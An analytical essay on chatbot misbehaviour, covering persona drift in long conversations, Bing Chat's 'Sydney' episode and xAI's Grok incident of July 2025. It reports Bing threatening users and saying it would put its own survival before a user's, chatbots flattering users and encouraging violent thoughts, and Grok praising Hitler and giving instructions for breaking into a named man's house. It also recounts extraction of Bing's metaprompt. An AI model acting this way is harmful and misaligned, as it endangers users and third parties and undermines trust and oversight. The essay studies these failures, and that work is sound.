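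Conversation length still plays a part. People rarely open by accusing a chatbot of hiding its feelings. They get there gradually, and their latest message depends on what the model wrote earlier, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A two-hour conversation leaves much more time for this than a five-minute one.

To separate the effects of length and content directly, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, compared long records of people using AI coding tools with meaningless text. They paused a copy of each session at various points, told the model to set the work aside, and asked it a question such as which programming language it liked best. They also asked the same question after mock-Latin placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns.

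After the filler, a model would typically say that it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python and explain why. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely a reply kept to the usual assistant manner. Both versions were equally long, so neither the length of the text nor the shrinking share of the system prompt can explain the gap.

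Across 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and it then declined slightly. In a separate test, some models changed almost at once, others changed after tens of steps, and one barely changed. These results fit the idea that the transcript gives a model evidence about the speaker better than the idea that a model behaves well until it has answered 15 questions. In the main comparison, models from other companies read a session from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and picked up its manner.

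### How far do later models drift?

*ContextEcho* reported mostly mild changes. The models became more willing to state preferences, and some wrote much longer answers than the user had asked for, but they continued to identify themselves as AI systems. The main automated judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but the five judges disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. A test added in September 2026 put Claude Opus 5 at a gap of 1.20, the largest in that round, and GPT-6 close to zero, so newer models are not uniformly more stable.

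Most of these changes were easy to reverse. A short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences brought nearly all scores back to the top of the scale in the same session. Repeating the original instructions had the same effect, so the wording of the reminder may not matter much.

Coding sessions are an easy test, though, because the user is not lonely or angry and is not trying to find out what the chatbot feels. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat records of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Such messages and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

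That is close to what happened to Roose, and it happened with chatbots released well after Bing Chat. But the records cannot show that length was the cause. Romantic messages also tended to come before long stretches of further conversation, so romance may keep people talking. The researchers leave both possibilities open. They selected people who had come to harm, so their figures do not show how common such conversations are among ordinary users.

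OpenAI has given an explanation similar to Microsoft's. After a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, the company wrote that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, 2025). OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that at first provides the number of a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI said outright that a long conversation can weaken the effects of training. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risks that emerge gradually.

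Bing Chat's threats are harder to match with the behaviour of other chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbot messages that Moore and colleagues studied showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement. When users confided violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Qwen's promise of eternal company also gave a lonely user what he or she seemed to want. These chatbots drifted towards their users, as Bing Chat did, in a sense, with Roose. But Bing Chat also argued with the *Avatar* user, insulted a reporter and told von Hagen that its rules mattered more than his safety. ChatGPT did become hostile in the parking disputes, but the researchers had given it one side of the argument.

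### The same number of turns, different characters

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that different models' replies diverge over the same number of turns, so length alone does not determine how a model's behavior changes. Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its wording and content. All the models' replies began in much the same region of this numerical space, but as the debates went on, each model's replies settled into a region of their own. The regions were still distinct when the researchers dropped the roles of supporter and opponent, and repeated runs of the same debate ended in similar places.

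When two different models debated each other, Claude Haiku's partners tended to pick up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So a conversation partner can change how a model behaves, as Scott thought Bing's users had done, but how much depends on the model.

Ko and Geiping also cite an odder case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols. Nobody had instructed the copies to do this. The model already had the tendency, and a long conversation gave it time to appear.

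None of these experiments used the 2023 Bing model, which had its own post-training and metaprompt, took in pages from a search engine, and may have been far less stable than the models researchers tested later. Microsoft could still be right that Bing Chat went wrong much more often in long sessions. The experiments make that plausible, especially for users who spent those sessions asking the chatbot about itself, and they suggest that limiting the number of turns was reasonable. They do not support a threshold of about 15 questions, since the measured effects often began within the first few turns. Over the same 15 or 20 turns, other models began to act like companions or mystics, or became only slightly chattier while helping with code. Bing Chat's sulking, threats and declarations of love must therefore have depended on something already present in the model or its instructions, even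 if long conversations brought them out.

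## Where did the Sydney persona come from?

When Bing Chat told Kevin Roose it loved him, it called itself Sydney. Microsoft had used that name internally for more than two years for chatbots that ran on different models. The quarrelsome, lovesick character of February 2023 seems to have been newer. It could have come from the model OpenAI supplied, from training the model did or did not receive, or from the text of the conversations.

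### The name and the tests in India

Microsoft started building chatbots for Bing in 2017, using software much weaker than OpenAI's GPT models. It began with separate bots for individual websites and by 2021 had moved towards a single bot, Sydney, that would answer general queries, according to a Slashdot summary of a history published by *The Verge*. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) quotes Microsoft's Caitlin Roulston, who called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" and said that tests had begun in India in late 2020.

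Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, gave more detail on Twitter in February 2023. He said that the tests had run mostly in India and Indonesia. The first version used Turing-Megatron, a language model that Microsoft had developed with the chip maker Nvidia, and the version running in February used the best model OpenAI had produced by then. Jordi Ribas of Microsoft wrote in his account of building the new Bing that OpenAI had shared that model in the summer of 2022. Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that it was GPT-4, according to Fortune (2023).

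People familiar with the early work told *The Verge* that Sydney had "far less personality" until late 2022. The name was older than OpenAI's model, but the personality appeared within months of that model's arrival. This timing suggests that the personality came from the new model or from something Microsoft did when fitting it into Bing. Microsoft may have rewritten the instructions and the training dialogues at the same time, so the timing is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of two models with the same prompt. An older model might also have lacked the fluency to keep up a quarrel for ten turns, whatever its training had taught it.

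Microsoft took much longer to acknowledge that testers in India had used GPT-4 before the launch. Its spokesman Frank Shaw first denied this to the *New York Times*, but the company later confirmed it. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam reports this in its summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. According to the investigation, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review AI systems before release.

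The instructions also kept the old name in use. In the metaprompt that Kevin Liu and Marvin von Hagen extracted, Microsoft called the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. This order required putting the name into the context of every conversation, so before the user typed anything, the model was working from a text about a character with a private name and confidential rules. Parakhin added that the real prompt would also contain sample conversations, which were missing from the published versions. If he was right, the model had examples of how Sydney talked, and the public has not seen the full set. The published rules include instructions to be entertaining and engaging, but none to be angry or romantic.

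### The complaint of November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named "Sidney". It "became rude" after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sofia. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) quotes its replies. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it said the idea was futile and called Gupta delusional or paranoid.

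The chatbot also wrote about a battle between its creator and "Sophia" and described itself as "perfect and superior", according to Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out, so the chatbot may have been copying some of the user's hostility. That would not explain the story about the creator's secret enemy. Windows Central linked the exchange to long conversations but did not give the number of turns.

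Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The AI researcher Gary Marcus at first suspected a hoax but later decided it was not one. The date is a good reason to agree with him, because anyone faking the exchange in November would have had to guess how Bing Chat would sound in users' screenshots eleven weeks later, in February.

The complaint had no effect at the time. A customer service representative asked whether it was about Bing, and another user wrote that the bot should be removed or fixed completely. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) reported these replies alongside a tweet in which Parakhin claimed that nobody had complained of such behaviour during a year of tests in several markets. Parakhin later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some cases.

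Microsoft had also tested the chatbot before its launch. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, said at the launch event that the model had played a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing. Parakhin later said that this simulated user was less creative than real people and "very nice by default". This is a serious weakness in a test for quarrels, because a usually polite model playing both sides will produce few conversations with provocation like Gupta's.

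By February, the internet was filling up with posts and articles about Sydney's outbursts, and Bing's software fetched them whenever a user asked the chatbot about itself. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, described this as a feedback loop in which each published outburst became material for the next one. The loop may well have made the February outbursts worse, and it probably contributed to the threat against von Hagen. But it cannot have created Sydney's hostile manner, because Gupta encountered it in November, before there was any such coverage to fetch.

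### What training had the model missed?

Branwen's larger claim was about post-training, which usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, companies adjust the model to write replies like those in sample dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes replies and people judge which are better. A second network learns to predict those judgements, and the company then adjusts the model towards replies that this network scores highly. OpenAI had used both methods on ChatGPT.

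Branwen suspected that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF, and had given it only a quick round of supervised training. He thought that OpenAI would not have wanted to share its human ratings, which were expensive to collect, and that Microsoft was in a hurry to launch before Google. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that the theory matched some of his own suspicions.

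The missing step could matter because sample dialogues mostly show conversations that go well, so a model that learns only from them gets little practice at recovering from a bad reply. If it writes something sulky at the fourth turn, the conversation no longer resembles the samples, and the model falls back on what it learned from the internet, where one sulky remark usually leads to another. In RLHF, raters see the model's own replies and can mark down the sulky ones, which teaches the model to return to its normal manner.

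Bing Chat's repetition, as in the quarrel over *Avatar*, fits this account. Base models often get stuck in loops, which RLHF tends to remove because raters dislike them. Branwen also argued that there was little time for RLHF, since Bing Chat launched only about ten weeks after ChatGPT. That argument is weaker, because Microsoft had had the OpenAI model since the previous summer.

Microsoft said little about how the model was trained. Ribas used the name Prometheus for the combination of Bing's search index with OpenAI's model, and explained how the system chose its searches and cited its sources. He did not mention RLHF, but he was writing about search for a general audience and did not describe any other post-training either. Bird said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour through fine-tuning. Branwen took her to mean supervised training only, but many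 engineers use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF, so her remark does not show whether the training included RLHF. It does suggest that OpenAI stayed involved in training the model after providing it to Microsoft.

The best evidence that the model was unfinished comes from a June 2023 report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training. OpenAI had reportedly said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Microsoft's spokesperson declined to comment on "rumors or speculation", according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

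The report deserves some caution. It described a tense partnership in which the two companies sometimes competed for the same customers, so people at OpenAI had a motive to blame Microsoft for the breakdown. But Microsoft's later admission about the tests in India makes it more believable that the company pressed ahead with GPT-4 faster than OpenAI wanted.

Branwen has treated the report as proof of his theory, but it supports some parts of the theory much better than others.

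| Part of the theory | Later evidence | How well it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Bing ran on GPT-4 | Microsoft confirmed it in March 2023 | Confirmed |
| The version was unfinished | Microsoft called it an early version; the *Journal*'s sources said it needed more training | Well supported |
| The model had no RLHF at launch | Neither company has said so | Possible, unproven |
| The personality came from the dialogues of Microsoft's older chatbots | Microsoft has not published its training dialogues | A guess |

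"Needed more training" could equally well describe a model with no RLHF or one with too little. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) distinguishes an early version, trained to follow instructions, from the launch version, which had further training to be helpful and harmless. Microsoft's copy could have been close to that early version, which was somewhere between a base model and a finished assistant.

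The most direct public evidence about RLHF at Bing is a remark Parakhin made on 1 March. Asked what the new tone settings changed, he answered that they used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts. So at least some of Bing's models had been through RLHF by three weeks after the launch. Branwen took the remark as a sign that the earlier models had not. It could equally mean that RLHF was already routine, and Windows Central wrote in late February that Microsoft would "continue" to use RLHF data. The wording of the tweet and the news story isn't enough to establish which reading is right.

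Parakhin also gave a more specific explanation than Microsoft's official statement that long chats confused the model. He wrote that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what. It then continued the pattern of the text, and the most likely continuation of an argument is more argument. Users could exploit this by being rude for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next line instead of writing its own. This would explain why Bing Chat repeated the *Avatar* user's phrases back to him, but not why it threatened von Hagen, apparently on the first turn, or declared its love to Roose, who had not declared any love for it to copy.

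Parakhin's explanation and Branwen's are compatible. Post-training teaches a model, among other things, to keep to its own side of a conversation, so a model with too little post-training would be more likely to slip into the user's side.

### Are larger models harder to correct?

In his post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger was surprised at how poor the chatbot's training appeared to be. He raised the more worrying possibility that Bing might run on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that this kind of behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, Microsoft might have done the usual training and found that it no longer worked well enough.

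Hubinger cited a paper he had co-written, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a language model write 154 sets of test questions, for example about whether an AI would mind being shut down. They then tested models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions and to express a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF made the models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

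The result on shutdown weakens the claim that Bing's behaviour was entirely due to missing RLHF. Von Hagen had got Bing Chat to write that it would probably put its own survival before his, and the paper suggests that more RLHF would not automatically have removed such statements. But the researchers scored answers to separate questions, given by models playing an assistant, and did not test whether a model would threaten a user or keep up a quarrel. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and it is unclear how GPT-4 compares because OpenAI has never published its size.

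The paper's finding that larger models agree more with their users also fits Bing badly, since Bing Chat refused to give way over the date and accused the user of wasting its time. A researcher who repeated the agreement test on OpenAI's models found the tendency in some post-trained models but in no base models. This gives Branwen a little support, since a Bing model with light post-training might have missed the stage that makes models agreeable.

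OpenAI soon provided a rough test of Hubinger's suggestion. In March 2023 it put GPT-4 into ChatGPT after months of further training, and there was nothing like Bing's wave of threats and declarations of love. The two chatbots also had different instructions and used web search differently, so training may not be the only reason for the difference. But if size had made the behaviour very hard to remove, GPT-4 should have shown much more of it in ChatGPT too. The better explanation is that Bing's version had not had enough of the right training.

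### A character in a text

None of this explains why the chatbot became Sydney in particular. A model with too little post-training could have failed in duller ways, such as writing gibberish or copying out search results. One possible explanation is that a language model plays characters.

In *Simulators* (2022), an essay posted a few months before Bing Chat appeared, the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a model such as GPT to the laws of physics, which govern every object without being objects themselves. In the same way, the trained network can produce many characters, each with its own aims, without sharing any of those aims. On this view, it makes sense to ask what a character in GPT's text wants, but not what GPT itself wants.

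Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea in *Role play with large language models*, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model can play without choosing an object, by giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If someone reruns the last step, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this view, the first reply came from a range of possible speakers rather than a finished Sydney, and each further line of text narrowed that range.

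This account makes the threat to von Hagen easy to understand. Many stories feature computers that guard their secrets and turn on people who threaten them. The chatbot's confidential rules, the search results about von Hagen leaking them, and his question about harm together resembled the start of such a story.

Roose's conversation set up a different kind of story. He asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the hidden side of a personality, and kept encouraging it to confide in him. In fiction, late-night confessions between two characters often lead to a declaration of love, and the metaprompt had already given the chatbot a hidden name to confess. In Gupta's conversation, the mention of a rival robot led to a plot about one. A model that continues a text in the direction it is already heading would naturally produce all these scenes, while a single hidden motive would be unlikely to.

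Experiments by Lu and colleagues give this view some support, because the one base model they could compare already had nearly the same range of characters as its post-trained version.

Role play does not explain how often each character appears. A polite assistant who declines to discuss its rules is also a plausible next speaker in von Hagen's conversation, and ChatGPT usually produced that character. The difference must lie in how strongly each model favoured the polite character, which depends on its post-training and instructions. Unless we know those, the role-play view fits almost any outcome. When Bing Chat returned to love after Roose's question about a rake, one can say that the long romantic conversation outweighed one question about gardening. If it had kept discussing rakes, one could say just as confidently that the new subject had changed the character.

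The threats could be dangerous even if this view is right. Shanahan and colleagues discuss the chatbot's remark to von Hagen about survival and warn that an AI playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real damage if it were able to act.

The most direct test would be to give GPT-4's base model, the version with Microsoft's training and the finished ChatGPT version the same metaprompt, search results and user messages. If the base model often became hostile and the finished version rarely did, the character would have come from the original training text and survived because of weak post-training. If only Microsoft's version became hostile, Microsoft's training would be the likelier source. Only Microsoft and OpenAI had all three models, and neither has published such a comparison. Outsiders cannot easily substitute a newer base model, because its training text probably includes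 news coverage of Sydney.

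## What did Grok post in July 2025, and what did xAI say had caused it?

Microsoft explained Bing Chat's breakdown in a few sentences and never published the tests behind them. xAI gave a much fuller account of Grok's. Three days after Grok praised Hitler, xAI published the instructions it held responsible, the hour they took effect and the minute it switched the chatbot off, so anyone can check its explanation against the dates of the posts. The explanation fits the worst posts, but some antisemitic replies appeared more than a day before the instructions took effect.

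### From "improved" to switched off

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Elon Musk called this a "major fail" and complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to Saeedy's (2025) *Wall Street Journal* article *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. On 21 June Musk asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok. Czopek reported that the answers included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real.

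On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He didn't explain what had changed.

Users soon shared strange replies from Grok, some dating back to 5 July (Daily Dot, 2025). *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many of them. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for remaking the federal government. It answered a question about Musk's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. In another thread, a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes and named Jewish executives. As recently as June, it had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic, according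 to eWeek.

xAI also rewrote Grok's public system prompt. Since May it had published the prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated record of every edit. In the new version, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. One X user whom thezvi quotes noticed that the rewrite had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results.

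Saeedy used the GitHub record to date the "politically incorrect" line to Sunday 6 July. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, put the change on Monday 7 July (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The GitHub record makes 6 July the better date for that line. The two accounts probably don't conflict, because eWeek reported several edits between Sunday and Tuesday, and Hansen may have meant a later one.

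At about 11 PM Pacific time on the Monday, xAI updated some of the software that supplies text to Grok. The public did not learn of the update until the end of the week.

On Tuesday 8 July, people began sharing Grok's replies about an X account named Cindy Steinberg. The account was probably a fake created to make people angry. It had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to anti-white activism and added a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. "Adolf Hitler, no question," Grok replied. When someone asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps.

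Grok also repeatedly called itself MechaHitler, a character from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Other users asked it for help attacking Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota with a large following on X. Grok gave them instructions for breaking into his house and used his posts to estimate when he would be asleep. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of posts about assaulting him or disposing of his body.

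xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 PM Pacific time that day. For a while afterwards the account either stayed silent or answered with images only, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. The table uses Pacific time, and its last column follows xAI's own dating of the faulty update.

| Pacific time | Event | Were the faulty instructions active? |
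|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok is much improved | No |
| 5–6 July | Odd replies spread, including those about Democrats and Jewish executives | No |
| 6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt | No |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | The software update takes effect | From now on |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and helps users threaten Stancil | Yes |
| 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok on X | Until now |
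| 8 July, about 4 PM | xAI issues its first statement | No |
| 8 July, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | No |
| 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant" | No |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI publishes its full explanation | No |

The famous posts are a selection of the worst ones. As thezvi points out, users had unlimited attempts at getting Grok to write something outrageous, and a message to Grok can contain invisible text that a screenshot doesn't show, so users may have prompted some of the worst replies more heavily than readers could see. In at least one case, a user had apparently offered MechaHitler as one of two names to choose from. The update also did not make Grok produce propaganda on every subject. It still gave answers that its right-wing users would have disliked, such as that Donald Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service had cost lives.

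According to thezvi, all reports were that the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab, stayed normal. This is evidence that something specific to the public account was necessary for the behavior, but it doesn't identify the cause. The public bot also had its own prompt, read the surrounding X thread and answered in front of an audience that was encouraging it. Similar replies from the private version could also have gone unreported, because other people would see them only if the user published them.

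### Three explanations in four days

The earliest explanations came from Grok itself. On 8 July it wrote that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", which many people shared as a confession. At about 3 PM Pacific time that day, close to the shutdown, it called its posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Neither remark has much value as evidence, because a language model cannot look up what its developers have changed and will produce a plausible story when asked for one.

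About an hour later, xAI posted a statement on Grok's account. The company wrote that it was removing the inappropriate posts and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It also thanked X's millions of users for helping it to "update the model where training could be improved". Such a ban presumably acts on finished replies without changing the model, but the remark about training suggests that the model itself needed correcting. xAI wrote this within an hour of the shutdown, so it may have been a stock phrase, but it shows that the company had not yet ruled out a problem with the model.

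On 9 July Musk gave a different explanation. "Grok was too compliant to user prompts," he wrote. "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." He said xAI was addressing this, but not whether the compliance came from training or from instructions. His explanation fits the threats against Stancil well, since users had asked for them.

xAI published its full explanation late on Friday 11 July, which was already 12 July further east. It began with an apology for Grok's "horrific behavior", as Engadget reported. In the thread, xAI (2025) traced the problem to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that prepares the text before the model reads it. The update had brought back what the company called deprecated code, a programmers' term for code that is out of use but has not been deleted. This code added a set of old instructions to Grok's context.

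xAI published all eleven added instructions. Several look harmless, such as those telling Grok to reply in the same language as the post and not to promise users any action. Others described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for speaking one's mind whatever others think, and as "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media.

xAI tested the instructions by ablation and named three "operative lines":

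- Grok tells it like it is and doesn't mind offending "politically correct" people.
- Grok should work out the tone, context and language of a post and match them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI, these three lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its own values and reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread, "including any hate speech". The company published no counts, such as how many hateful replies remained when it removed one line and kept the other two, and did not report whether any single line was enough to cause them. "Operative" could mean that each line did some harm on its own or that they did harm only in combination.

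xAI also described its usual safety checks. Before connecting a new model to the X account, it tests the model alone, and then tests the whole system, including the prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. The faulty update was a change to the software around the model. The company didn't explain how it had got past the checks, but it reported that it had since put additional "pre-release processes" in place, so the old ones had probably not covered such changes well enough.

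xAI still put part of the blame on users, writing that it had disabled Grok "due to increased abusive usage" and had rebuilt the system "to prevent further abuse". Users were certainly provoking Grok that afternoon, but on its own this wording would suggest that xAI had shut down a working chatbot because of its users.

Musk's explanation and the thread are compatible, because instructions to mirror users and keep them engaged would make a chatbot more compliant. The statement about training is harder to reconcile with them. Either the model needed more training, in which case deleting some old instructions did not solve the whole problem, or the statement was wrong. xAI did not return to the point. Over the four days, the company's explanations shifted from the model's training, to the chatbot's eagerness to please, to software outside the model. An honest investigation could easily have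 gone the same way, since engineers often start with a vague suspicion and then find a specific bug. The shift also suited xAI because it had just released a new model, Grok 4. Willison recorded that Grok 4 had its own trouble with questions about its surname and its opinions.

### What was independent of the model?

xAI named the update as the root cause, then wrote, "This is independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok." The sentence can mean two quite different things.

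xAI's statement can mean that the company made the change outside the model. In that case, nobody retrained the network or altered its weights on the night of 7 July, and only the text that the software gave it changed. This is the natural reading, since "this" in the statement refers to the update. It is also believable, because adding text to a prompt takes one edit to the software. The private version behaved well, which fits the claim that the model had not changed for everyone.

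The sentence can also mean that the hateful behaviour did not depend on the model, so any chatbot given the same instructions would have done the same, or that the model contributed nothing to it. xAI offered no evidence for either claim, because it reported ablations only on Grok.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarised xAI's explanation as blaming a faulty system prompt "rather than the underlying language model". That is a fair summary of the impression xAI gave, but xAI's statement was about where the change was made, not which part was at fault. A change made outside the model can still produce bad output partly because of how the model responds to it.

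Several sentences in xAI's own explanation suggest that the added instructions alone did not cause the posts. The instructions called for frank, engaging replies that matched the tone of a thread, and they contained no hateful text for Grok to post. The network determined the content of those replies, and on some threads it matched the tone by endorsing Hitler. A different network given the same three lines might have produced sarcasm or a joke, or refused to answer.

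### Core values that gave way to a style rule

Willison (2025) quotes the part of the thread in which xAI wrote that the three lines steered Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" so that the reply would engage the user. Grok could only ignore values that it had, so xAI was assuming that Grok had values that would normally have prevented such replies, and that it still had them after the update but an instruction to be engaging had overridden them.

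xAI didn't specify where these values were. They may have been in the instructions. One of the eleven old lines told Grok to "stick strongly to only your core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". The model would then have had a sentence about its beliefs and some sentences about style in the same text, and followed the ones about style. Nothing in a prompt settles which of two conflicting sentences wins. That depends on what the model learned in training about which instructions to take seriously.

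The values may instead have come from post-training. If so, a request to be engaging undid part of that training, at least in some threads. xAI wrote that Grok prioritized earlier posts instead of "responding responsibly or refusing to respond to unsavory requests", so the company expected refusals to be normal.

On either account, xAI was describing its model's disposition to write things it would otherwise refuse to write when instructed to match people's tone and entertain them. The company presented this as a fault in the instructions, which were certainly bad ones for a bot that answers strangers on X. But a restaurant that tells its waiters to be chatty and match the customers' mood does not expect them to praise Hitler to a table of neo-Nazis, because it relies on them to know the limits without being told.

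Truth-seeking and neutrality may also have been weak protection against hate speech, since neither directly forbids it. Grok had often presented its claims about Jewish people as facts that others were too timid to mention. A model that treats truth-seeking as a willingness to offend could write such replies without ignoring its values.

Microsoft had also blamed mirroring for Bing Chat's behaviour, but Bing Chat had no known instruction to mirror anyone, while Grok's old instructions explicitly told it to reflect the tone of a post. That instruction would explain why Grok mirrored people but not how far it went, since a person asked to match the tone of a conversation would normally stop well before recommending camps.

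### Which replies fall inside the 16 hours?

xAI wrote that the update was active for 16 hours. From 11 PM on 7 July to 3:13 PM on 8 July is 16 hours and 13 minutes, so the figures agree. Everything that Grok posted on 8 July, Pacific time, before the shutdown falls inside that period, including the praise of Hitler and the instructions for attacking Stancil. The sudden jump in severity within a day of the update is good evidence that the update mattered.

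The replies about Democrats and Hollywood came earlier. Amin (2025), in *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*, covered both for the Indian outlet NewsX, under a headline that mentioned "Jewish Execs". The article was published at 8:26 AM on 7 July in India (7:56 PM on 6 July in California), about 27 hours before the update took effect. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* traces reports of strange behaviour to a Gizmodo article published on Sunday 6 July. MobileSyrup embedded a Grok post dated 7 July in which the chatbot defended its comments on Hollywood and called the patterns it had described "well-documented".

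The old instructions cannot have caused these replies unless xAI got its own dates wrong. This does not strictly contradict the thread, in which xAI set out to explain the "undesired responses" it noticed on the morning of 8 July. The weekend replies were also milder, and Grok mostly attributed its claims to "critics" or "theories". But xAI did not mention the weekend replies or explain what Musk had meant by an improved Grok.

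Grok's posts on Sunday showed much of the same pattern before xAI added the lines it later blamed. The Hollywood thread began with a user's post that watching films becomes almost impossible "once you know". When another user asked what there was to know, Grok listed complaints that included anti-white stereotypes. Users then steered the conversation towards Jewish people with a series of leading questions, and each time Grok agreed and went a little further. xAI later wrote that the old instructions had caused Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", which it was already doing on Sunday.

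Something else must explain why Grok did it. xAI could have retrained the model, as Musk had promised in June, or changed how the software chose its sources. The public prompt edit of 6 July is a less likely cause of the reply about Democrats, because one user in that thread remarked at the time that the published prompts had not changed. The user suspected the search system. Grok may also not have changed much. Musk's announcement invited people to look for differences, and people who try hundreds of leading questions will find some bad answers in any chatbot. The June reply about "Jewish control" suggests a real change, but it is only one reply.

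xAI's explanation fits some of the 8 July posts better than others. The old instructions best explain the Stancil threads, where users asked for something vile in a joking tone and Grok joined in. They explain the Steinberg replies less well. The original post mocked dead children for being "fascists", so a chatbot that copied the post's leanings would have mocked them too. Grok instead attacked the author and brought in her surname. It may have picked this up from other people in the thread, or written what a certain type of angry X user would write, which the instruction to reply "just like a human" may have encouraged. According to The Decoder, some antisemitic comments also appeared in threads without any clear prompting, and mirroring does not explain those unless the provocation was not visible.

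The word "deprecated" raises another problem, because it suggests that Grok had used the instructions before. Saeedy reported that the line about being "extremely skeptical" was in the prompt xAI published on 16 May, which supports the claim that the added text was old. If Grok used the whole set in the spring and never called itself MechaHitler, then something newer must have helped cause the behaviour, such as a retrained model or the rewritten public prompt. xAI has not published the dates when Grok last used the full set, so it is unclear whether Grok was using all of it in the spring.

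### The line xAI removed and the lines it blamed

On the night of 8 July, xAI deleted the instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Three days later, it blamed Grok's posts on three other lines. One of these contains the words "politically correct", so many readers confused it with the deleted instruction. The Decoder, for instance, described the outdated instruction using words from the public prompt.

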